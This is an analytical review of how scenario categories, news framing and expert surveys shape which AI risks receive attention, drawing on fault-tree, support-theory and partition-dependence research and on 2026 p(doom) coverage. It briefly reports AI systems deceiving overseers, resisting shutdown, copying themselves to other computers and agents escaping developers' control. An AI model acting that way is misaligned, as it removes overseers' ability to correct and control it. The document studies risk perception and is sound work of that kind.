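# How the scenario categories used for AI futures steer which risks receive attention

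## How a list of outcomes can direct attention

People who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort it into a small number of outcomes. Newspapers contrast doom with utopia, survey researchers ask experts to choose from a set of grades, governments compare slow progress with fast, and AI companies keep lists of the dangers they test for. Any such list is an outcome taxonomy, meaning a set of categories for possible futures or harms.

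Nobody can think about every possible future, so some sorting is unavoidable. But readers, experts and officials tend to think and plan in terms of the list they are given, and an outcome that isn't listed separately may get less thought than its likelihood or severity deserves. It is uncertain how far this has happened with AI. The general tendency has been documented for longer, starting with experiments in the 1970s in which people considered why a car would not start.

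### Four kinds of taxonomy

The simplest taxonomy is a scale from good to bad. AI Impacts uses one with five grades, from extremely good to extremely bad, in its surveys of AI researchers. Respondents can place almost any future on such a scale, so it has few obvious gaps, but it doesn't show how that future came about.

A list that sorts harms by cause might include deliberate misuse, accidents, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. No such list is complete, so its makers often add a catch-all "other" category for any outcome the list does not name.

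Planners often prefer to sort AI futures by whether capabilities level off, improve steadily or improve very fast. These rates of progress commonly form the basis of a scenario set, a few contrasting stories of the future written to test plans rather than to predict what will happen. The rates can cover every possible speed, but two societies with equally capable AI could still differ in nearly everything else.

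Another kind is the branching story, which follows one chain of events to a fork and describes what happens on each side. It can show causes, timing and the people involved together, but it leaves out every path the author did not write. Real documents mix these kinds. For example, a story may branch according to the speed of progress and have endings placed on a scale from good to bad.

Gradual disempowerment is a useful test case for what a taxonomy omits. In this outcome, humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. This can happen without an attack or a malfunction, so a list of causes built around attackers and faulty systems has no obvious place for it.

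Stalled progress is a future in which AI capabilities level off. It can cause harms such as a market fall or misplaced preparation. A list of the dangers of powerful AI will not include these harms, because they come from powerful AI failing to arrive.

A mixed outcome is neither a catastrophe nor a success, or is good for some people and bad for others. On a scale from good to bad, it tends to land in the middle, alongside a future in which little changed. That grade is defensible as an average, but it leaves out most of what people would want to know, such as who benefits and who is harmed.

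### The car that would not start

Engineers use fault trees, branching diagrams of the ways a system can fail, to estimate how dangerous a reactor or a waste store is. Someone has to decide which branches to draw. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein 1978, reprinted 2012) tested whether people notice when branches are missing.

In one experiment, college students saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh labeled "all other problems". Two other groups saw shorter versions with only three named branches and the catch-all. The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divided them among the branches. Every group's instructions, reprinted in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980),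 included the warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

The share for "other" grew by much less than the share that the full-diagram group had given to the deleted branches. If people had kept the missing causes in mind, the two amounts should have been equal.

| Group that saw a pruned diagram | "Other" with the full diagram | "Other" with the pruned diagram | Answer consistent with the full diagram |
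|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students (no starting, ignition or mischief branch) | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students (no battery, fuel or engine branch) | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics (no starting, ignition or mischief branch) | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Students shifted most of the probability of the removed branches to the branches that remained. Among those who saw the first pruned diagram, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43% and the fuel system's from 19% to 31%, although nothing about batteries or fuel had changed.

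The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people. That description is slightly harsh, because with the same branches missing, the students moved about a sixth of the deleted share into "other" and the mechanics moved about two fifths. Knowledge seems to have helped, though the mechanics' groups were small (13 people saw the full diagram) and their answers were still far from consistent.

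In a second study, people who saw a pruned diagram also judged a starting failure less likely overall, so the shorter list made the whole problem seem smaller. When Fischhoff and colleagues split one branch into two, people judged the same causes to be more important.

The groups' answers were inconsistent in a way that favoured whichever causes their diagram named. The experiment cannot show which group was right about cars, because the full diagram was also only one way of dividing up the causes, and the people who saw it may also have given "other" too small a share.

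In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) found that people underestimated "other" mainly because the missing causes did not come to mind, a problem known as availability. Ambiguity about which branch a cause belonged to made the underestimation worse. Russo and Kolzow also tested whether participants trusted the diagram's maker and so assumed, as they reasonably could, that any cause left out was minor. They varied how credible the diagram's cover story was and could trace none of the underestimation to credibility. If the same holds for lists of AI risks, a note admitting that the list is incomplete will not do much, since participants in the original experiment had such a note and still underestimated "other".

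### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of results like these. Their proposal was that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some degree of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence a person can summon for it. The judged probability of A as against B is then

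P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. The central assumption is that spelling out a description, which psychologists call unpacking, generally adds support. "Death in an accident" has less support than "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident", though both cover the same deaths. Suppose the short description has a support of 2 against 8 for all other causes of death. Its judged probability is 20%. If the longer description raises its support to 3, the judged probability becomes 3/11, or about 27%.

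It follows that breaking an outcome into specific cases makes it seem more likely, and doing the same to its alternatives makes it seem less likely. The probabilities people give should still add up to 100% when there are only two possible outcomes, but to more than 100% when there are three or more and people judge each one against the others without those being listed.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested these predictions in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995) by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half of them estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above"; the others did the same for five named diagnoses and "none of the above". On average, physicians with the short list gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%, while those with the long list gave the same possibilities, some of them now named, a total of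 69%. The probability given to gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, fell from 31% with the short list to 16% with the long one.

In another of their tests, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four prognoses, from death in hospital to survival beyond ten years. The four averages added up to 164%. When medical students judged only whether the man would survive his hospital stay or die during it, the two averages added up to 99%, as the theory requires. The excess appears when people judge one named possibility against several unnamed ones. Separate questions about different AI catastrophes have that form, which gives some reason to expect that the probabilities people give will add up to too much.

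Unpacking a category into particular instances does not always make it seem more likely. Edward Wisniewski and colleagues compared general descriptions of events with versions that named particular instances, and found no sign that naming instances generally raised the judged probability. When the instance was untypical, the judged probability fell. They suggest that people think of a category in terms of its typical members, so an untypical example makes the whole category seem less likely. However, a more recent article on travel choices, *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), calls the unpacking effect robust. This evidence suggests that a longer description usually makes a category seem more likely, but a strange example of AI catastrophe could make catastrophe seem less likely.

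### The pull towards an even split

Support theory concerns how much a description brings to mind. A related effect, which Fox and Clemen (2005) called partition dependence in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, depends on the number of categories. Probability judgments change with how someone has divided up the possibilities. They proposed that people start from an "ignorance prior", which gives every category an equal probability, and then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough. They found the effect in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, who design such questions for a living, showed it too.

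This account can explain the car diagram results without assuming that people forget the deleted causes. An even split over seven branches gives the three deleted branches and "other" a combined 57%, while an even split over four branches gives "other" only 25%. Anyone drawn even partly towards an even split will therefore give "other" too little in the pruned version. Fox and Clemen argue that availability, ambiguity and the wish to please the experimenter cannot fully account for partition dependence. Their argument is compatible with Russo and Kolzow's finding, since both mechanisms may be at work.

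A simple formula shows the size of the effect:

p = a/n + (1 − a)q

Here q is the person's own belief about one outcome, n is the number of categories, a is the strength of the pull towards an even split (0 for none, 1 for a complete one) and p is the answer the person gives. If someone privately puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 2% and the pull is 0.3, their answer on a list of five categories is 0.3/5 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 7.4%. On a list of ten, the same belief gives 0.3/10 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 4.4%. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a survey about AI.

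Dividing the outcome itself has the opposite effect. Splitting extinction into two kinds, each with a private belief of 1%, turns the five-category list into a six-category one, and the two answers add up to 11.4%. The pull also changes small probabilities the most, proportionally. With five categories, a belief of 20% stays at 20%, a belief of 60% drops to 48%, and a belief of 2% more than triples. The design of the list therefore matters most for rare catastrophes.

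*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which presents a general model of how people form such judgments, treats the pull as what one should expect of a reasoner who has little information and so no reason to think one option more likely than another. This defence of the pull has some force for AI, where there is no past record of comparable events to learn from. Its weakness is that whoever wrote the question chose the number of options, which is not evidence about the future.

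*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) instead models people as having a definite belief but reporting more evenly spread probabilities because they also prefer to stay noncommittal. An analyst can then work back to the hidden belief. The simple formula also allows this. Given answers of 7.4% and 4.4% on lists of five and ten, only a pull of 0.3 and a belief of 2% fit both. Researchers could estimate how much of a survey's result came from the list by asking the same question with two different lists, provided the pull was equally strong for both.

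The effect has held up fairly well, though it is smaller than first reported. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four studies from a 2003 article by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, this time with 603 Americans. The studies changed only the wording of a question. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, and "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven. The median answer was about 24% with the first wording and 15% with the second. Another question was whether the hottest day would fall on a weekday. Because five days in seven are weekdays, the seven-way wording should raise the answer here, and it did, from 60% to 71%.

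Three of the four studies matched the original results, mostly with smaller effects. A question about which of thirty stocks would rise the most showed no reliable difference between wordings. Neither did the one study in which people chose between a sure $10 and a bet on such a stock. In that study, 21% took the bet with the two-way wording and 24% with the thirty-way wording, compared with 23% and 11% in 2003. The change from 2003 may be partly because the original participants had a chance of being paid according to their choice and the new ones did not.

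### From category to priority

A taxonomy can affect priorities by at least three routes, and the experiments address only one of them, its effect on what people judge likely. Even there, the evidence for effects on action is weaker than the evidence for effects on judgment. Redelmeier and colleagues found that 32% of medical students recommended a head scan after reading a long list of possible diagnoses, compared with 20% after a short one. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the grouping of options shifted how people divided money among beneficiaries, though less so among people with relevant experience. This result is the closest to a grant-maker's work. The failed betting study and *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* count against an effect on action. In the latter, unpacking raised people's estimates of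 carbon emissions but had no direct effect on switching their mode of travel.

A list of outcomes can also direct attention by influencing what people measure, even if no one makes an error of judgment. Survey researchers collect answers for the categories in their questionnaire, and companies build tests for the dangers on their list. After a few years, there are trends, thresholds and specialists for the named categories and very little data on anything else. A funder who asks for evidence before spending money will then find it mostly for those categories.

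Finally, a list of outcomes can direct attention through an office's mandate. When a law or company policy names the risks an office must assess, the office devotes its staff, budget and reporting to those risks. An official may think gradual disempowerment is the most likely bad outcome but have no authority to commission a report on it if the statute covers only attacks and accidents.

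## News coverage and the probability of doom

Novelists and film-makers imagined futures with intelligent machines long before any public office had the job of assessing them. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal draw on a survey of 300 fictional and non-fictional works to sort these visions into four hopes, each paired with a fear. They treat control as the link between each hope and its fear.

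The hope for much longer lives ("immortality") goes with the fear of losing one's identity ("inhumanity"). A life free of work ("ease") could turn into redundancy ("obsolescence"). AI that fulfils people's desires ("gratification") could leave them with no need for each other ("alienation"), and AI that gives some people power over others ("dominance") could turn against its owners ("uprising"). Cave and Dihal claim this pattern only for Western stories in English.

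In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented a one-sentence version of each story to a sample of 1,078 people in the UK. Those who had heard of AI said whether they knew the story, how they felt about it and whether they thought it would come true.

| Story | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
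| Ease (hope) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Gratification (hope) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Two of the four hopes worried more people than they excited. The sentence for dominance described smarter weapons strengthening "our military power", and twice as many people found it concerning as exciting. Any scheme that sorts outcomes into good and bad has this difficulty, because someone has to decide where to put outcomes such as military power, which is good mainly for whoever holds it.

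All eight stories assume that AI works, so none covers stalled progress. The sentence for obsolescence partly covers gradual disempowerment. It described people relying too much on machines, which replace the need for humans in jobs, relationships and socialising. That is close to a loss of influence over the economy and culture, but it leaves out the state. Cave and colleagues had meant the sentence to be about jobs, and they acknowledge that its wording overlapped with alienation.

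### What the news covered from 2022 to 2024

Extinction does not appear to have dominated news coverage of AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by 168 outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify articles that described effects of AI and to summarise each negative effect. They found 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles, or 38% of the sample. Societal risks were the most common of their six categories, followed by risks to legal rights, unsafe content and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental risks.

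*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same researchers, analyses 31,252 articles from six countries over the same period. Its categories come from the MIT Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier taxonomies of AI risk. The most common category was "Socioeconomic & Environmental", so environmental harm, which came last in the researchers' other analysis, was part of the leading category in this one. The samples differ, but much of the change must come from the categories, since a topic with little coverage of its own ranks first if it shares a category with jobs and inequality.

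Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning ones wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks. A reader's idea of the main danger from AI may therefore depend partly on which outlets they read.

Both samples are incomplete because they include only articles that were free to read, about a quarter of the links in the larger study and a sixth in the smaller. The counts are also a poor measure of prominence, since extinction could be rare in the news as a whole and still be the story people remember.

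Some researchers prefer to sort coverage by attitude. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes an analysis of AI news with four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and effective accelerationism, which favours developing AI as fast as possible. This scheme helps show who disagrees with whom, but it is less useful for distinguishing harms, because job losses and biased decisions would both count as immediate risks. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that the familiar stories had polarised opinion on AI. One pointed out that stories about superhuman AI are easy to tell, which doesn't mean that superhuman AI is the greatest risk.

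### The resignation post of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic after four months, warned on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the post had over 110 million views, and by 10 September Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million.

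More senior people had given similar warnings to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference. One is that Americans had turned against data centres during 2026 and were more willing to believe the worst of the industry. The other is an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is little evidence of whether he is right.

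### One word for several outcomes

The episode made p(doom) a subject of general news. The term refers to the single probability a person assigns to AI leading to catastrophe, but people disagree about what counts as catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

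The word "doom" also covers several causes. Axios described people using AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, systems that deceive their overseers and resist being shut down, and AI that improves itself faster than anyone can follow. These call for different precautions. Screening orders for synthetic DNA might stop a terrorist but would do little about an AI system that copies itself to other computers. A single percentage doesn't show how much of the risk each precaution would address.

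News reports nevertheless set the figures side by side.

| Person | Figure | Outcome, as reported | Deadline, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | "Human extinction" (Axios) or "AI-driven catastrophe" (Lichtenberg) | None |
| Dario Amodei | 25%, or 10–25% | Things go "really, really badly", or a catastrophic outcome | None |
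| Elon Musk | About 20% | p(doom), undefined | None |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | p(doom), undefined | None |

Only Hubinger's estimate has both a definite outcome and a deadline. Two articles report the same range from Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, for what could be two different events. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25% probability to an outcome that might not involve any deaths.

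Suppose someone gives extinction a 3% chance, a collapse of civilisation short of extinction 4%, and a permanent loss of control that most people survive 8%. Their p(doom) is 3% if doom means only extinction, 7% if it includes collapse, and 15% if it also includes loss of control. The time period matters as much as the definition. If a 10% risk over ten years came from a constant yearly risk, it would be about 4% by the end of 2030 and 65% over a century. Few people expect the risk to be constant, but the example shows why we learn little from comparing a ten-year figure with one that has no end date.

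The reporting also blurred the dates. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described the warnings of Coxon, Hubinger and a third researcher, Samuel Marks, as being about "this decade", but Hubinger's estimate extended to 2036. Marks gave no number, and spoke of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" that could happen in the next few years.

Other statements fit the format even less well. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, said only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expects that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and then most people could die. His p(doom) could be high or low, depending on how likely he thinks people are to build it that way.

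Axios compared a 10% p(doom) with an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of planes. The comparison conveys how the figure sounds to outsiders, but an aircraft maker would have test results and decades of flights to go on, whereas Hinton has called estimates like his own "a wild guess". Without a similar record for AI, nobody can check whether Hubinger's number is better founded than LeCun's dismissal, though the lack of a record is no reason to think the danger is smaller.

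Gradual disempowerment, which CBS News reported on in October 2026, would count as doom under the broadest of these definitions because humanity would have lost control over society. The causes that Axios listed all involve an attacker or a system that escapes its overseers, so gradual disempowerment is hard to find among them. A reader could therefore accept a broad definition of doom and still picture only sudden forms of it.

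### What politicians did next

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their proposed ban on superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, so it was not a response to the post. Sanders's office gave two reasons for the ban in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*: several recent cases of AI agents escaping their developers' control, and the companies' failure to act on earlier promises to pause. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

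A rush of political statements followed the post. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, who had called for urgent action within three days. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session, and Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Lichtenberg reported that a former UK Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

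Politicians with more power to act were less concerned. Republican leaders in the House gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and the AI-related bill that Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to the floor the following week was about data centres. President Trump said on 10 September that he had no such concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

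Sanders briefed fellow senators on 16 September, with AI experts present, and a week later he and Casar unveiled the bill. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. The report describes the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. An OpenAI researcher who endorsed the bill said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", which excludes mixed outcomes.

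Sanders and Casar's bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of planning and executing "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". The bill therefore treats disempowerment as something an AI system could plan and carry out. If people lost their influence because thousands of firms and agencies each replaced staff with ordinary AI, no system would have planned it, and this part of the definition would not apply.

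Given the timing, Coxon's post probably led many lawmakers to speak about extinction that week when they otherwise would not have. It cannot have prompted the ban, which was already public. Calls for action do not show that budgets or regulation changed.

### Whether doom crowds out present harms

Critics have complained for years that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Nature* made this case in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues more recently argued that influential governance agendas can leave documented social and environmental harms less visible.

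The complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms depends on several claims that need separate evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines, among other things, whether such talk has caused politicians to focus on the future and whether that focus would reduce efforts on current problems. It finds little support for the complaint, since attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and in some cases has grown. But attention to AI as a whole was rising, so present harms could have gained attention and still have received less than they would have without the talk of existential risk.

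An experiment can avoid that problem by comparing people who have seen doom stories with similar people who have not. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

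Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate risks and a third about benefits. The control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be consistent across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits for capability, likelihood and impact. "Capability" was how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" was the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows the effects of the existential headlines on these ratings. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of effects tested, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically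 significant.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
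| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If doom stories drew attention away from present harms, the ratings for immediate risks should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, though only one rise was statistically significant. The seventh, the rated impact of immediate risks in Study 2, fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce this fall. Its reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, though a very small one remains possible.

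Participants in Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reached a compatible view in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that concern rises when messages are about nearby harms such as lost jobs, and that warnings of extinction had not produced sustained public mobilisation. The enormous view counts for Coxon's post over a week complicate this a little, but they don't amount to sustained mobilisation.

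Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias or job losses. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

The questions named the immediate harms, so participants did not have to think of them unaided, which is where people in the car experiments went wrong. This limitation matters particularly for taxonomies. A closer test would show people the doom headlines and then ask what worries them about AI, without giving them a list.

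Ratings also require no trade-off between risks. A participant can give every risk a higher score, but an editor who leads the front page with extinction cannot lead it with a biased hiring system on the same day. Researchers could apply Allaham and colleagues' method to articles from before and after 8 September 2026 to see whether coverage of other harms fell.

Legislators face a similar constraint. When Solender was writing, the House had four more days in session before the November election, and time spent on one AI bill couldn't be spent on another. The senior Democrat on one committee wanted a select committee on AI partly so their own staff wouldn't have to spend time learning the subject. An experiment on the public cannot show how people choose when time and staff are this scarce.

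Reading five headlines once also can't reproduce the effect of months of coverage, because an availability cascade works by repetition. Long exposure might make extinction the first thing people think of when they hear about AI, or it might make them tire of the subject.

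## Two kinds of question put to AI experts

The people whose p(doom) figures appear in the news each decide what counts as doom. A survey avoids part of this problem by asking everyone the same question, but the questions differ greatly between surveys. Some researchers ask experts how good or bad advanced AI will be for humanity. Others ask experts to suppose that AI has caused a catastrophe and to say which catastrophe it was. If an expert answers the first question by giving a 5% chance of disaster, we still don't know whether money should go to preventing wars or to controlling AI systems. The second question can identify war as the most likely cause, but not whether the danger is large enough to spend money on.

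### Five grades from good to bad

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked published AI researchers how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run. The term meant unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and respondents had to assume that such machines would exist at some point. They divided 100% probability among five grades of impact: "extremely good", "on balance good", roughly neutral, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". Only the two extreme grades came with examples, which were fast-growing human flourishing and human extinction.

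*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the two later surveys. The 2022 survey drew 738 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, a response rate of 17%. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues and drew 2,778 participants, a response rate of 15%.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
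| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | not given | 14% | 9% |
| Share of respondents giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | not given | 48% | 38% |

The 5% median is the middle answer when researchers' answers are ranked, not the share of researchers who expect disaster. It stayed the same from 2016 to 2023, perhaps because people tend to answer in round numbers, but other measures of opinion changed. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the share of researchers who gave the worst grade a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. A year later, the mean answer had fallen by a third.

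In 2023, 68% of respondents were optimists, meaning that they gave good outcomes a higher total probability than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still put at least 5% on "extremely bad", which is about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 = 0.33). For example, someone who answers 25%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 5%, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", gives good outcomes 65% and bad ones 15%, but also gives something like extinction a 5% chance. Since 58% of the whole sample put at least 5% on "extremely bad", optimists made up more than half of the people who did so. Similarly, 59% of pessimists put at least 5% on "extremely good".

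Each participant also answered one of three questions that asked directly about extinction. The share who gave the outcome a probability of at least 10% depended on the wording.

| Outcome in the question (2023) | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" impact, as one of five grades | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years | 41% |
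| The same, with no time limit | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 51% |

These answers don't fit together well. The worst of the five grades covers extinction and, on most readings, other terrible outcomes, so it should have received the highest probabilities, but it received the lowest. Partition dependence could explain this, since an even split gives each of five grades 20% but gives "yes" 50% on a yes-or-no question. Or some researchers may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad.

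The last two rows are also in the wrong order. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. With groups of 1,321 and 661 people, the four-point gap could be chance, but support theory predicts a gap in this direction when a question names a cause.

### What the example of extinction does

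Human extinction is the only example of an extremely bad outcome that respondents see. Careful readers will take "e.g." to include other outcomes of similar badness, but the example sets a high standard because few outcomes are as bad as everyone dying. A researcher who expects a lasting worldwide dictatorship may therefore choose "on balance bad", the same grade a colleague might give a modest rise in unemployment. In 2022 respondents gave "on balance bad" an average of 17%, compared with 14% for the worst grade, but the data don't separate mild outcomes from severe ones within that 17%.

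AI Impacts had the opposite worry, that people might use the worst grade for many outcomes less serious than extinction. It added two of the extinction questions in 2022 to check, and the medians were 5% and 10%. It therefore guesses that much of the probability given to the worst grade refers to disasters on the scale of extinction. That seems reasonable, but similar medians are weak evidence that people understand two questions the same way. The added questions also combine extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment, so they can't show how much of the probability belongs to each.

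Gradual disempowerment could fit almost any of the five grades. Someone who values human control over society for its own sake would probably call its permanent loss extremely bad, while someone who cares mainly about comfort and health might call the same future good if the machines looked after people. The extinction questions are clearer because they count any permanent and severe disempowerment, however slowly it happens.

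The survey has no category for stalled progress, since respondents must assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, even if they doubt it. If a researcher gives such machines a 60% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if they do, the researcher's overall probability of that outcome is 3%, but the survey records 5%. It also leaves out whatever might go wrong in the other 40% of cases.

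Two researchers who both expect the same events, with AI enriching some countries and ruining others, may choose different grades because they weigh the gains and losses differently.

Another part of the 2023 survey asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven specific scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Two scenarios near the bottom are close to gradual disempowerment. In one, automation leaves most people economically powerless, and 47% thought this deserved the same level of concern. In the other, AI systems with the wrong goals reduce the role of humans in making decisions. As Grace and colleagues acknowledge, a scenario may cause concern because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the answers don't show which reason respondents had in mind.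 Only 115 people added a concern of their own under "other". The rest may have thought the eleven sufficient, or they may not have thought of anything else, as happened with the pruned car diagrams.

### Who replied, and how much the wording matters

A response rate of 15% could seriously bias the results if researchers who were already worried about AI were more likely to take part. Grace and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they were. Participants were paid, which gave people a reason to respond even if the subject didn't interest them, and the invitation described the topic broadly without mentioning risk. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. Only 10.3% of participants said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, a surprisingly low share if campaigners had made up most of the sample.

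These are good reasons to doubt that activists dominated the survey, but they don't rule out a smaller bias. Participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, so if they were somewhat overrepresented, the averages would be too high. In the extreme case, where everyone who ignored the invitation would have put less than 5% on the worst grade, the share of all contacted researchers at or above 5% would be about 9% instead of 58%. Nothing suggests a gap of that size, and response rates like this are normal for a large survey of specialists.

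Grace and colleagues cite two other surveys with lower figures. In one from 2019, 524 machine learning researchers used the same five grades and gave "extremely bad" a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 3%, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave it 0.38%.

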